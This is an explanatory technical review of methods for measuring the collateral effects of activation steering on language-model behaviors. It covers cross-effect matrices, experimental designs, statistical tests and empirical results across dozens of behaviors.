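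Giving every metric equal weight is still a choice about how much each side effect counts. To get a single score, Yang and colleagues rescale eleven side-effect metrics by their ranges and take the plain average. Five concern ability at tasks, five concern safety and reliability, and one concerns fluency. Social bias counts twice and truthfulness once because the bias test they chose produces two scores. They also record an improvement as a negative loss, so a gain on one metric can offset a loss on another.

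A steering method called A-PSR had an average side effect of 0.11 in a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model. On a set of 50 concepts, it cut the relevance of replies to the user's instruction by 0.48 points but fluency by only 0.07, both on a scale from 0 to 2. The average doesn't show this difference. Yang and colleagues also found that the ranking of methods changed from metric to metric, so a developer who cares mostly about one kind of harm may prefer a method that does poorly on the average. Pan and colleagues subtract average spillover from the intended effect to get a single score, so a method can also improve its score by suppressing the other values.

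### Steering two behaviors at once

All of these totals assume that the experimenter steers one behavior at a time. Suppose the developer steers concision and refusal together. Additivity predicts a change in uncertainty disclosure of −0.3 + 0.2 = −0.1. Suppose that the measured change is −0.5. The difference is the interaction:

−0.5 − (−0.3 + 0.2) = −0.4

The model may now refuse in a single sentence, whereas a refusal of normal length would have explained what it was unsure about. Whatever the cause, the loss is five times as large as the matrix predicts.

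An interaction also makes the average indirect effect depend on how often each behavior is steered. If the experimenter steers each one with probability 0.5, steering for concision changes uncertainty disclosure by −0.3 in the half of runs without refusal steering and by −0.7 in the other half, which averages −0.5. The average effect of refusal steering on uncertainty disclosure similarly falls from 0.2 to 0. The average indirect effect changes from 0 to about −0.13, and it would be closer to 0 if the experimenter steered less often.

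Evidence on how steering directions combine is mixed. In *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering* (2026), adding directions for output language, jailbreaking and conciseness worked reliably once each had a suitable layer and strength. The combination worked better the closer the directions were to perpendicular. In *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026), applying two directions at once weakened the intended traits by at least 15 percent under every method of combining them, and one trait often dominated the other.

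*ORBIT* (2026) offers a geometric explanation. At one layer, the directions for "concise" and "expert" were partly opposed, with a cosine of −0.45, while those for "casual" and "empathetic" overlapped, with a cosine of 0.46. Adding the two directions in a pair can therefore partly cancel the first pair and exaggerate the second.

Detecting an interaction between two steering directions takes four measurements: no steering, each direction alone, and both together. Neither a weakened trait nor an overlap between the directions is enough to establish one. If scores responded in proportion to the activations, steering for "concise" alone would already have a negative cross-effect on "expert", and the sum of the two directions' matrix rows would still predict their combined effect.

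### Exposure mappings

An experimenter can test all eight ways to switch steering on or off for three behaviors, but dozens of behaviors have too many combinations to test, so some must be treated as equivalent. An exposure mapping is the rule that determines which ones. *Estimating Average Causal Effects Under General Interference* (Aronow and Samii, 2013) writes it as a function f(z, θᵢ), where z is the full list of treatments and θᵢ describes unit i. In the paper's study of a school anti-conflict program, θᵢ recorded a student's friendships, so the mapping could distinguish students who took part from students whose friends did.

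Using a mapping to predict outcomes carries an assumption. If two lists of treatments give unit i the same exposure, they must give it the same outcome:

Yᵢ(z) = Yᵢ(z′) whenever f(z, θᵢ) = f(z′, θᵢ)

The choice of what the mapping retains therefore determines what the experimenter assumes about cross-effects:

| What the mapping retains | Exposures with 3 behaviors | Exposures with 52 behaviors | Assumption |
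|---|---|---|---|
| Own treatment | 2 | 2 | Steering other behaviors has no effect |
| Own treatment, and whether any other behavior is steered | 4 | 4 | Which others, and how many, makes no difference |
| Own treatment, and the number of others steered | 6 | 104 | Which others makes no difference |
| The full list | 8 | About 4.5 quadrillion | None |

Counting the other steered behaviors fails in the example because it groups treatments with opposite effects. Steering concision alone lowers the uncertainty disclosure score by 0.3 and steering refusal alone raises it by 0.2, yet both give uncertainty disclosure the exposure "one other behavior steered." A mapping that retains only the treatments with large entries in the uncertainty column might be better, but it would still miss a behavior that has no effect alone and a large effect in combination.

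Aronow and Samii leave the choice of mapping to the analyst's judgment about how far interference reaches. Analysts usually use a mapping both to define an effect and to encode an assumption about what causes what, and *Causal inference with misspecified exposure mappings* (2021) separates these two uses. The mapping "one other behavior steered" defines an effect on uncertainty disclosure. This effect is −0.05 if the experimenter steers concision and refusal equally often, the same as the indirect effect in the vaccine notation. But the mapping is false as an assumption about the model, and a developer who used the −0.05 to predict the result of steering for concision would be badly wrong.

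The same paper warns that experimenters generally can't test whether a mapping is correct. With a language model, however, they can run the same prompts under two lists of treatments that the mapping treats as equivalent and compare the scores. They can't check every pair, but one clear difference is enough to reject the mapping.

### Side effects as departures from a request

*A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (Chang, Schnabel and colleagues, 2026) defines side effects without treatments or potential outcomes. It studies requests to rewrite a text, such as "make this harder to read and a little longer." Fixed formulas score each text from 0 to 1 on reading difficulty, formality, vocabulary variety and length, so each text is a point in four-dimensional space. Let z₀ be the original text's point, z* the point the user asked for and ẑ the point for the model's output. The steering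 error is the distance between z* and ẑ.

Chang and colleagues split this error into a part that lies along the requested movement, from z₀ to z*, and a part at right angles to it:

Miscalibration = length of the error along the request / length of z* − z₀

Orthogonality = length of the error at right angles to the request / length of ẑ − z₀

Miscalibration measures how far the model overshot or undershot the request. Orthogonality measures side effects as a proportion of the distance the text actually moved.

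The calculation also works with the three behaviors as dimensions. Suppose the developer wanted concision to rise by 1.0 and nothing else to change. Steering for concision produced the movement (0.9, −0.3, −0.1). Concision fell short by 0.1, so miscalibration is 0.1. The unwanted movement has length √(0.3² + 0.1²) ≈ 0.32 and the whole movement has length 0.95. Orthogonality is the ratio of the two, about 0.33. The same request gives an orthogonality of 0.41 for uncertainty disclosure and 0.22 for refusal. Steering for refusal did no damage in the medical example, but it has side effects here because every unrequested movement counts as an error, whether or not anyone minds it.

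Side effects were large in the rewriting experiments. Chang and colleagues gave models 2,048 requests, pairing each of 64 texts with 32 goals. Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters, had a median orthogonality of 0.718, the lowest in the Llama family. Larger models were better at moving a text the right distance but hardly better at leaving other attributes alone. When asked to make a text harder to read, with no mention of formality, Llama 3.3 tended to make it more formal too.

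A model can keep orthogonality low by changing the text very little. Before any extra training, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model returned the original text unchanged in 13 percent of cases in one test. Chang and colleagues then trained it by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for outputs that score well. When the reward depended only on orthogonality, the average side effect fell from 0.147 to 0.025, but miscalibration rose from 0.986 to 1.463. A side-effect score is therefore hard to interpret without a measure of the effect on the target.

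Orthogonality also includes errors in the requested behaviors themselves. Suppose a user asks to raise concision and refusal by 0.5 each, but they rise by 0.9 and 0.1. The error is at right angles to the request, so miscalibration is 0 and orthogonality is 0.62, although nothing outside the request has changed. In a cross-effect matrix, this error would not count as a side effect on a non-target behavior.

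The baseline for a cross-effect is the same model unsteered, while Chang and colleagues use the original text. If a model makes everything it rewrites more formal, whatever the user asks for, their measure counts the added formality as a side effect of every request. If they compared rewrites made with and without the request for harder-to-read text, the added formality would appear in both and cancel out.

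## How should an experiment estimate collateral effects?

An estimate of an effect depends on what the experimenter compares the treated units with. Aronow and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment in Kenya that Haushofer and Shapiro reported in 2018. The experimenters chose villages at random, then gave about $400 to a random half of the households in each chosen village. Three years later, average monthly consumption was as follows:

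| Households | Monthly consumption |
|---|---|
| Recipients | $235 |
| Untreated neighbors in the same villages | $188 |
| Households in control villages | $217 |

Recipients consumed $47 a month more than their neighbors but only $18 more than households in control villages. The neighbors consumed $29 less than households in control villages. In the terms of the vaccine trials, the direct effect is $47, the indirect effect, or spillover, is −$29, and the total effect is $18. An analyst with data from the treated villages alone would have credited the program with the full $47, although $29 of that reflects a loss to the neighbors.

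A positive spillover instead makes the benefit look smaller than it is, as with the fertilizer that reached untreated plots. The textbook chapter *Interference and Spillover Effects* describes a later Kenyan experiment with transfers of about $1,000, in which untreated households in heavily treated areas consumed more than they otherwise would have.

### Why an "untouched" behavior is a poor control

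The same mistake is easy to make with a language model. Difference-in-differences subtracts the change in an untreated group from the change in a treated group, so that anything affecting both groups equally cancels out. A developer using this method might steer a model for concision and subtract the change in a behavior that they assume the steering didn't affect.

If steering also changes the control behavior, the method returns the true effect minus that spillover. In the previous section's invented matrix, steering for concision raises concision by 0.9 and lowers uncertainty disclosure by 0.3. With uncertainty disclosure as the control, the method gives 0.9 − (−0.3) = 1.2, which is a third too high. Steering for refusal raises refusal by 1.0 and uncertainty disclosure by 0.2, so the same control gives 1.0 − 0.2 = 0.8, which is too low.

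*Local Interference* (O'Riordan and Gilligan-Lee, 2025) uses a toy example to show when the subtraction works. Suppose that unit 1's treatment raises its outcome by α and a spillover from unit 2 adds β. Unit 3 is untreated but receives the same spillover, so its outcome is β, and subtracting it from unit 1's outcome leaves α. If unit 1's treatment also changes unit 3's outcome by δ, the subtraction leaves α − δ. The method therefore needs a control that the treatment doesn't affect. An experiment on collateral effects can't assume that a given behavior is unaffected, because that is what it is supposed to find out.

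The unmodified model, run on the same prompts and scored by the same judge, is the equivalent of a control village. Subtracting its scores from the modified model's gives the effect on the target and every cross-effect, without assuming which behaviors stayed the same.

### Steering one behavior at a time

The simplest design steers each behavior on the list in turn, leaving the others unsteered. The experimenter first needs to find a suitable range of steering strengths, because very strong steering garbles the text and changes every score. Ong and colleagues used the widest range in which the text stayed coherent. One of their coherence tests required that steering raise the text's perplexity, a measure of how poorly the unsteered model predicts it, by at most 20 percent.

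Within that range, the experimenter fits the straight line described earlier to each prompt's scores at several strengths. For one prompt and one behavior, its slope is

slope = Σ (α − ᾱ) s / Σ (α − ᾱ)²

where α is the strength, ᾱ is the average strength and s is the score. Suppose that a prompt's expertise scores are 3.3, 3.2, 3.0, 2.9 and 2.6 at strengths −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. The top of the fraction is −1.7 and the bottom is 10, so expertise falls by 0.17 per unit of strength, or by 0.68 over the whole range. The average over all prompts is one entry of the cross-effect matrix.

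A slope can miss damage that occurs in both directions. If the five scores were 2.5, 2.9, 3.0, 2.9 and 2.5, the slope would be 0, even though strong steering either way lowers the score by half a point. General loss of quality may well follow this pattern, so the experimenter should also compare the score at each strength with the score at zero. Ong and colleagues tested for curvature and found slight curves in 12 to 23 percent of prompts, depending on the model, compared with the 5 percent expected by chance.

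This design estimates each cross-effect in an otherwise unmodified model, but it can't detect interactions. The work also grows quickly with the number of behaviors. With 96 prompts and 20 replies to each, every steered behavior takes 1,920 replies, so a list of 67 takes about 129,000. Scoring each reply on all 67 behaviors takes about 8.6 million judgments. Doubling the list doubles the number of replies and quadruples the number of judgments. Testing every pair among 52 steerable behaviors this way would add 1,326 combinations and about 2.5 million replies.

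### Steering several behaviors at random

Before each reply, the experimenter can toss a weighted coin for each behavior and steer every behavior whose coin lands heads. To estimate how concision steering affects expertise, the experimenter compares the average expertise of all replies with and without concision steering. The other behaviors are equally likely to be steered in both groups, so the effects of steering them cancel on average.

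If a separate fair coin flip decides whether to steer each behavior in each reply, every reply helps to estimate the effect of steering every behavior. With 52 behaviors and a budget of 5,300 replies, steering one behavior at a time leaves 100 replies for each behavior and 100 for the unsteered baseline. With coin flips, each comparison is between two groups of about 2,650 replies. If the scores are equally variable in both designs, the standard error (the typical size of the error in an estimate) is about five times smaller with coin flips.

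But using a fair coin flip to decide whether each behavior is on would add about 26 directions to the activation at once, which would probably garble the text. If each behavior instead has a 5 percent chance of being on, the average reply has 2.6 directions added. Each comparison is then between about 265 replies with the behavior on and 5,035 with it off, and its standard error is still less than half that of steering one behavior at a time. The real advantage is somewhat smaller because the other directions also add variation.

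This design estimates the average direct and indirect effects defined in the previous section. It can in principle detect interactions, but any two behaviors are both on in only about 13 of the 5,300 replies.

The comparison also doesn't estimate the effect of switching everything on. *Interference and Spillover Effects* simulates a network in which a unit's own treatment adds 1 to its outcome and having any treated neighbor adds 1.5. The difference between treated and untreated units was 1.0, because the spillover reached both groups equally, but treating every unit would have added 2.5. A developer who plans to use ten directions together should test them together.

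### Drawing the number first

Two-stage randomization, the design used to estimate the four vaccine effects, first draws how many behaviors to steer and then which ones. An experimenter might assign a third of the replies to 1 steered behavior, a third to 5 and a third to 20, alongside an unsteered baseline. Comparing the behaviors left unsteered at each level shows whether collateral effects grow in proportion to the number of steered behaviors or faster. If each of 52 behaviors were instead steered independently with 5 percent probability, a reply with 20 steered behaviors would almost never occur.

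The Kenyan experiment had two stages, but either none or half of the households in each village received money, so it can't show what would happen if everyone did. In a French experiment on job-placement help, described in the same chapter, the share of job seekers who got help ranged from 0 to 100 percent depending on the area. Job seekers without help found jobs more slowly in areas where more of the others got it. A trial within a single area would have used these displaced job seekers as its control group.

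With a language model, the experimenter can run the same prompts at every level, so randomization only determines which combinations to try. The result is an average over pairs, so the number of replies needed for each level doesn't have to grow with the number of pairs, but the experimenter can't tell from the average which pair caused the damage.

### Weighting by the probability of exposure

Random designs need one more correction when the experimenter pools results across behaviors. Suppose the exposure of interest is "not steered itself, but at least one related behavior is," and a fair coin flip decides whether to steer each behavior. A behavior with one related behavior has this exposure with probability 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, while a behavior with three has it with probability 0.5 × (1 − 0.5³) = 0.4375. The second behavior will appear more often in the pooled data for this exposure, and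 it may also have the larger cross-effect.

In 160 replies, we would expect 40 exposed scores for the first behavior and 70 for the second. If the exposure lowers the first by 0.2 and the second by 0.6, the plain average of the 110 changes is about −0.45. The average over the two behaviors is −0.4. To recover it, the experimenter divides each observed change by the probability of its exposure, adds up the results, and divides by the number of behaviors and replies:

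(40 × −0.2/0.25 + 70 × −0.6/0.4375) / (2 × 160) = −0.4

This is the Horvitz–Thompson estimator. Aronow and colleagues explain that it is unbiased if every unit has some chance of every exposure and the exposure mapping is correct. Its weakness is that rare exposures get enormous weights. If a fair coin decides whether each behavior is steered, a behavior with 20 related behaviors is steered alone in about one reply in two million. The Hájek estimator reduces this problem by dividing by the sum of the weights, but it is slightly biased. In the textbook chapter's simulated network, it cut the spread of the estimates from 0.49 to 0.28.

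Economists need these weights because they see each household under only one assignment. With a language model, the experimenter can often avoid them by averaging the scores within each behavior first, then averaging the results. This gives −0.2 and −0.6 for the two behaviors, and so −0.4 again overall. Weights remain useful when there are so few replies that some behaviors never have the exposure.

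Weighting doesn't correct a wrong exposure mapping. Aronow and colleagues simulated an experiment with 400 units in which treating everyone had a true effect of about 58. An analysis that ignored interference underestimated this effect by 23 on average, while one that allowed for treated neighbors was off by about 1. But the second analysis's estimates varied nearly twice as much, so its typical total error was larger. More data would reduce the variation but not the bias.

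| Design | What it can estimate | Main cost or limit with n behaviors |
|---|---|---|
| One at a time | Each cross-effect with nothing else steered | Replies grow with n, judgments with n² |
| Several at random | Each cross-effect, averaged over what else is steered | Few replies contain any given pair |
| Two-stage | Average spillover at each number of steered behaviors | Does not show which pair is responsible |
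| All combinations | Every effect and interaction | 2ⁿ combinations |

The two random designs are most useful when an intervention will combine several directions. If a developer plans to use only one, steering along that direction alone measures its collateral effects directly.

### Placebos and matched conditions

A cross-effect may come from the size of the steering vector rather than its direction. To check this, the experimenter repeats the test with placebos, which are random vectors of the same length. Placebos can also change behavior. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) steered an OLMo model toward and away from social events, and a random vector lowered the measure of such events by 6.6 percentage points at one strength and 7.8 at twice that strength. At the lower strength, the real vector still moved the measure by 23.7 points one way and 17.8 the other, relative to the random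 vector.

One placebo doesn't show how much the effects of random directions vary. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) used eight and divided each effect by the standard deviation of the placebo effects. With only eight, a real direction that was no different from the placebos would still have the largest effect of the nine about 11 percent of the time. Reducing that chance to 5 percent takes 19 placebos.

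Placebos are especially important when a summary uses absolute values, because noise alone makes such a summary positive. If every true cross-effect is zero and each estimate has a standard error of 0.05, the average absolute estimate will still be about 0.04.

Another check uses a task in which the target behavior doesn't occur. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (Fafuła, 2026) tested models whose refusal direction had been removed from the weights by having them bet on whether stocks would rise or fall. The unmodified models never refused this task, so fewer refusals couldn't explain a change in the bets. On a task that the original model sometimes refuses, the average answer might change simply because the modified model answers questions the original would have declined.

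The two models also need identical prompts and software. One of the modified models in the stock experiment came with an outdated chat template, the code that formats a conversation before the model reads it. This template wrapped the instructions in stray brackets and symbols, so Fafuła discarded the results and reran the model with the original template. An earlier pilot had compared two models compressed with different tools. Decisions in the pilot varied between repeated samples in 45 percent of cases, compared with 5 to 9 percent in the clean experiment. Fafuła attributes the difference largely to the compression and a more complicated prompt.

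Adjusting for the length of the replies is less straightforward, because it removes part of the cross-effect: any loss of expertise that comes from shorter replies. The adjusted figure estimates only how much expertise would change apart from the change in length, and even that estimate is valid only if nothing else affects both length and expertise.

### How many independent observations?

With 96 prompts and 20 replies each, an experimenter has 1,920 scores but not 1,920 independent pieces of evidence. Replies to the same prompt resemble one another, and so do their responses to steering. Ignoring this makes the standard errors too small. If the correlation between errors within a prompt is 0.5, the 1,920 scores carry about as much information about an average as 183 independent ones, because

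1,920 / (1 + 19 × 0.5) ≈ 183.

An experiment should cluster its standard errors by prompt. Ong and colleagues do this by reducing each of 96 prompts to one slope and calculating the standard error from those slopes. More replies per prompt make each slope more precise but don't reduce the variation between prompts, so beyond some point adding prompts improves the estimate's precision more than adding replies does.

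The right cluster depends on what the conclusion should generalize to. Stocks in the same week share market news, so Fafuła resampled the 18 whole weeks rather than the 21,600 individual decisions. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* clustered errors by steering vector, which suits a claim about a kind of vector because running a thousand prompts with one vector tests only that vector.

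### Testing the claim that nothing else changed

A large matrix produces false alarms. With 52 steered behaviors and 66 non-target behaviors for each, there are 3,432 possible cross-effects to test. Even if none of them were real, testing each at the usual 5 percent level would flag about 172.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged results. It sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, compares the k-th with a limit of 0.05 × k/m, and flags every result up to the last one at or below its limit. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there is no effect. Suppose five tests give p-values of 0.003, 0.012, 0.021, 0.045 and 0.30. The limits are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05, so the procedure flags the first three. The stricter Bonferroni correction compares every p-value with 0.05/5 = 0.01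 and flags only the first.

Both corrections reduce false reports of side effects, but they also make real ones harder to detect. A stricter correction therefore makes an intervention appear to have fewer side effects, which is a problem for anyone who wants to claim that it is safe. Ong and colleagues treat every entry that fails the test as zero, which is reasonable for mapping the main patterns but does not establish that those entries are zero.

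An experimenter who finds no effect should report the smallest effect the experiment could have detected. For a single test at the 5 percent level with an 80 percent chance of detection, that effect is about 2.8 standard errors. In Ong and colleagues' experiment, the smallest detectable change was typically 0.10 to 0.12 points on the four-point scale, so smaller changes could easily have gone unnoticed.

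A count of zero is also uncertain when the sample is small. *Behavioral Couplings* found no second behavior in a Qwen model without special fine-tuning, but it used only ten questions per condition, with one reply to each. Zero cases in ten is compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with a true rate as high as 26 percent. The count was zero at every layer and strength tested, which makes a rate that high less plausible, but every condition used the same questions, so the results don't show how the model would respond to others.

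Suppose that a developer steers for concision and decides in advance that a change in expertise of up to 0.15 points either way is acceptable. Two experiments give these invented results:

| | Experiment A | Experiment B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 25 | 400 |
| Average change in expertise | −0.20 | −0.06 |
| Standard deviation across prompts | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Standard error | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| p-value for "no change" | 0.11 | 0.046 |
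| 90 percent confidence interval | −0.41 to 0.01 | −0.11 to −0.01 |

Experiment A found no significant change, but this doesn't show that expertise is safe, because the data are compatible with a loss of 0.4 points, far more than the developer would accept. Experiment B is more reassuring even though it found a significant change, because a loss of more than 0.15 points is very unlikely.

An equivalence test puts this reasoning into a formal procedure. Its usual form is a pair of one-sided tests, which Schuirmann examined in a 1987 paper on whether two drug products deliver equivalent amounts of a drug to the body. One test has to reject the hypothesis that the true change is −0.15 or lower, and the other has to reject the hypothesis that it is 0.15 or higher. For experiment B, the two test statistics are

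(−0.06 + 0.15)/0.03 = 3.0 and (−0.06 − 0.15)/0.03 = −7.0.

Both statistics lie beyond their critical values of about 1.65 and −1.65, so experiment B shows equivalence at the 5 percent level. Experiment A does not, because its first statistic is −0.4, which is below 1.65. Checking whether the 90 percent confidence interval lies entirely inside the margin gives the same result. A developer who is concerned only about losses can use the lower test alone.

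The developer has to choose the margin before seeing the data. Otherwise, they could choose a margin of 0.45 afterward, and experiment A would pass. They also have to justify the margin by how the model will be used, since a drop of 0.15 points might be trivial for expertise but serious for refusal of dangerous requests.

Claiming that none of 66 non-target behaviors changed by more than the margin requires all 66 tests to pass. The tests need no correction for multiple comparisons. If any behavior has a harmful change beyond the margin, its test has at most a 5 percent chance of passing, so the chance that all 66 pass is also at most 5 percent. Even if every true change is zero and each test independently has a 90 percent chance of passing, all 66 pass in only about one in a thousand experiments. With the spread and margin above, about 390 prompts would raise each test's chance of passing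 to 99.9 percent, and all 66 would then pass about 94 percent of the time.

### When the scores are wrong

None of these tests helps if the scores measure the wrong thing. An LLM judge that rates every reply half a point too high does little harm, because the error cancels when the experimenter subtracts the unsteered scores. Errors that change with the intervention are harmful. For example, a judge biased against short replies will underrate replies steered for concision. Using more prompts makes the estimate more precise but doesn't remove this bias.

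A second judge is only a partial check on the first, because two language models may share a bias. Ong and colleagues' two judges agreed closely, with a rank correlation of 0.93. But when one of the researchers rated replies for 15 behaviors without seeing the judge's scores, their agreement with the judge met the preset standard of 0.70 for only four behaviors. This test used only 20 replies per behavior, and a language model drafted the ratings before the researcher corrected them.

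Human ratings can also correct the estimate, provided they cover both steered and unsteered replies, because the judge's bias may differ between the two. Suppose the judge's scores show a loss of 0.5 points in expertise. On a random sample, it rated unsteered replies 0.1 points lower than people did, and steered replies 0.3 points lower. The difference in bias accounts for 0.2 points of the measured loss, so the corrected loss is 0.3 points.

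Multiple-choice tests avoid the judge, but steering may move the model toward an answer's letter rather than its meaning. Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *What Does Activation Steering Control?* using NormBank, a collection of everyday behaviors labeled taboo, normal or expected in a given setting. They built the steering directions with A standing for taboo, B for normal and C for expected, then reassigned the letters while keeping the directions fixed.

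Consider a direction meant to move answers from taboo to expected, where C originally stands for expected. If A stands for expected instead, a direction that follows meaning should favor A, while one that follows letters should still favor C. The original assignment can't distinguish these two cases, and under it steering moved the scores by 4.63 on a logarithmic scale. Under the five other assignments, steering moved the scores toward the original letters by 3.00 to 4.13. Movement toward the intended meanings ranged from −0.97 to 2.18, so under some assignments steering moved the model away from the intended answer.

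The effect came mostly from activations late in the prompt, after the model had read the answer options. When Gao and colleagues built the directions from activations before the options appeared, the effect fell from 0.218 to 0.004 on a separate probability scale. But on Social Chemistry 101, a set of judgments about everyday actions, steering followed the meanings more than the letters under all five reassignments.

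MMLU, the standard check of general ability, is a multiple-choice test, so a steering direction that includes a push toward the letter C will lower the score on questions whose answer is A and raise it on questions whose answer is C, without any change in knowledge. Shuffling the letters exposes this bias, but it doesn't replace a test of free-form answers. Gao and colleagues also tested published steering directions in two Llama 2 models. The direction for refusal had a large effect on multiple-choice scores and no clear effect on written replies. The direction for sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, did not raise the multiple-choice score but made written replies more sycophantic.

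### Side effects nobody listed

Every design so far starts from a list of behaviors, so it misses any side effect not on the list. Wibisono and Wang (2026), in *Causal Inference with Unstructured Outcomes*, propose a method that searches for the difference instead. Their main example is a hospital that wants to know how an AI writing tool changes doctors' notes without deciding in advance whether to look at length, formality or something else.

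The method turns each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and looks for a scoring function g that gives every text a value between 0 and 1. For any such function, the effect of the treatment is an ordinary average treatment effect:

θ(g) = mean of g(Y(1)) − mean of g(Y(0))

where Y(1) and Y(0) are now whole texts rather than scores. The method picks the function with the largest θ(g), which Wibisono and Wang call the maximally contrasting feature. If any function is allowed, the best one gives 1 to texts that the treatment makes more common and 0 to those it makes less common. Suppose that steering changes the shares of plain, hedged and bulleted replies from 50, 30 and 20 percent to 40, 15 and 45 percent. The best function gives 1 to bulleted replies and 0 to the others, and its θ is 0.25.

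In the hospital, the method has to adjust for the possibility that doctors use the tool more for some patients than for others. A steering experiment doesn't need this adjustment, because the experimenter runs every prompt with and without steering. The experimenter trains the scoring function on replies to some of the prompts, then reads the replies with the highest and lowest scores and looks for recurring differences.

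When Wibisono and Wang tested the method on sentences whose formality they had tied to the treatment, it learned to score formal sentences higher. They also found changes that depended on context, such as a treatment that made family advice more formal and entertainment posts less so. The answer was known in these tests, but side effects are harder to find in a steered model because the largest difference will usually be in the targeted attribute. If a model is steered toward concision, the method will probably detect that its replies are shorter. The experimenter can reduce this problem by choosing a representation that leaves out length as far as possible, but one that leaves out too much will also hide side effects.

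The learned score may mix several attributes, and an attribute can contribute to it just because it often occurs with another. For instance, politeness may help identify the treated notes even if the tool mainly made them more formal. Wibisono and Wang therefore describe the method as exploratory. A developer who notices more bulleted lists among the high-scoring replies still has to define that behavior and measure it on prompts not used in the search.

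## How much else changes when one behavior is steered?

When Ong and colleagues steered one behavior at a time, between a third and a half of the other behaviors they measured changed measurably. Most of these changes were small, and many followed the same pattern. Other researchers have measured fewer behaviors but compared several steering methods or tested the steered models on harder requests. Some of the changes they found were much larger.

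### A matrix of 67 behaviors

Ong and colleagues used three open models with 4 billion (Gemma 3), 12 billion (Gemma 3), and 7 billion (Qwen2.5) parameters. The 67 behaviors they studied include asking clarifying questions, using analogies, avoiding new software libraries, and refusing borderline requests.

A behavior can change only on prompts where it might appear. A request to fix a bug, for instance, gives a model little reason to show empathy. The researchers therefore used six sets of 16 prompts each: ambiguous requests such as "Book me a flight," coding tasks, questions about a supplied document, messages from upset customers, creative writing tasks and borderline requests on sensitive subjects.

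The researchers built each direction from about 50 pairs of prompts and added it near the middle of the network. The whole matrix took about 128,000 replies per model. An LLM judge, Gemma 4 with 31 billion parameters, scored every reply on every behavior, nearly always on a scale from 1 to 4. Each score is the average of the four ratings, weighted by the judge's probability for each. For example, if the probabilities for ratings 1 through 4 are 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.2, the score is 2.8. This method picks up many small shifts that whole-number ratings would hide.

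After the Benjamini–Hochberg correction for false positives, 33 percent of the possible cross-effects were significant in the smaller Gemma model, 49 percent in the larger one and 50 percent in Qwen. Steering one behavior changed about 22 others on average in the smaller Gemma model and 32 or 33 in the other two. The number varied widely depending on which behavior was steered. In the smaller Gemma model, steering initiative changed 36 other behaviors, while steering detection of harmful intent changed only 9.

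The median significant cross-effect was 0.20 points in the smaller Gemma model and 0.25 in the other two. These figures measure the change between the strongest steering against a behavior and the strongest steering toward it. If scores change linearly with steering strength, steering from zero in one direction would produce about half as much change. Among the significant effects, 7 percent exceeded half a point in the smaller Gemma model, compared with 22 or 23 percent in the others.

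Steering in random directions changed scores by only about 0.007 points, even at 7.5 times the usual strength, but this placebo test covered just six cells and one random seed.

### From terse to elaborate

Some of the largest cross-effects in the smaller Gemma model were:

| Steered behavior | Measured behavior | Change in score |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining policies clearly | Initiative | +1.09 |
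| Working toward a solution | Giving examples | +1.04 |
| Initiative | Giving examples | +0.91 |
| Minimal answers | Giving examples | −0.92 |
| Explaining policies clearly | Punchy advertising copy | −0.89 |

Directions that made replies more elaborate raised other behaviors that take up space, such as giving examples, and lowered punchiness. Steering toward minimal answers did the reverse. One pattern of this kind explains about 64 percent of the variance in the matrix for each of the three models. It treats every cross-effect as the product of two numbers:

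effect of steering behavior i on behavior j ≈ aᵢ × bⱼ

Here aᵢ measures how much more elaborate replies become when behavior i is steered, and bⱼ measures how much the score for behavior j rises when replies become more elaborate. For the 52 behaviors that could be steered in a Gemma model, the 52 values of aᵢ and 52 values of bⱼ capture most of the information in the 2,652 cross-effects.

Ong and colleagues also calculated how many patterns the matrix contains in effect. If pₖ is the share of variance that pattern k explains, the effective number is

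1 / (p₁² + p₂² + p₃² + …)

Five equally strong patterns give a value of 5, and a single pattern that explains everything gives 1. After the measured behaviors were rescaled to vary by the same amount, the values for the three models were 4.6 to 4.9, compared with 23 to 26 for randomly shuffled matrices.

The behaviors vary fairly independently in unsteered replies, where the strongest pattern explained only 9 to 10 percent of the variation in scores. They move together under steering, and the list of behaviors alone doesn't explain why they do.

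Reply length partly explains the pattern. The directions that pushed replies furthest toward its elaborate end also tended to lengthen them most, with a rank correlation of 0.93 or 0.94. But length alone explained only 11 to 19 percent of the variance in the cross-effects, and the pattern remained after the researchers adjusted the judge's scores for reply length. Elaborate replies seem to differ in content as well, for example by including more suggestions and explanations.

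Cho and colleagues found a similar grouping when they changed style with a prompt instead of a steering direction. They collected 12 common style words from 127 papers on chatbots and measured how asking for each one affected all 12 qualities. Asking for detailed, outgoing or expert replies usually produced longer ones, while asking for concise or efficient replies produced shorter ones. Longer replies tended to seem friendlier and more empathetic. The loss of expertise in concise replies, described at the start, fits this pattern.

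Restoring the lost quality can undo the intended change. When Cho and colleagues asked Llama-3-8B-Instruct for replies that were both concise and expert, the judge picked them as more expert than neutral replies 71 percent of the time, up from 28 percent when the prompt asked only for concision. But it picked them as more concise only 48 percent of the time, down from 81 percent. Asking only for expertise gave the same two percentages, so adding "concise" to that prompt had no visible effect. When they kept the concise prompt and steered the model toward expertise, the judge picked the replies as more expert 66 percent of the time and as more concise 37 percent of the time.

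Other pairs don't conflict in this way. Asking the same model to be curious in everyday conversation made its replies seem less empathetic than neutral ones, with a win rate of 44 percent. Asking for both qualities raised the win rate for empathy to 88 percent and for curiosity from 82 to 93 percent.

The contrast between terse and elaborate replies also leaves much of the matrix unexplained. In Ong and colleagues' experiment, between 43 and 50 percent of the significant cross-effects came mostly from other patterns. In the two Gemma models, other patterns also accounted for more than half of the effect on four central safety behaviors, measured by squared size. In Qwen, most of the effect on those behaviors followed the terse-elaborate contrast. A developer who checks only whether replies have become longer or shorter could therefore miss a change in refusals.

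### Effects that reverse

In the smaller Gemma model, steering toward thoroughness increased uncertainty disclosure, but steering toward uncertainty disclosure reduced thoroughness. Among pairs of behaviors with significant effects in both directions, 18 to 26 percent had effects with opposite signs like these (39, 95 and 53 pairs in the three models). Nearly all of these pairs still had opposite signs when Ong and colleagues retested them on separate halves of the prompts.

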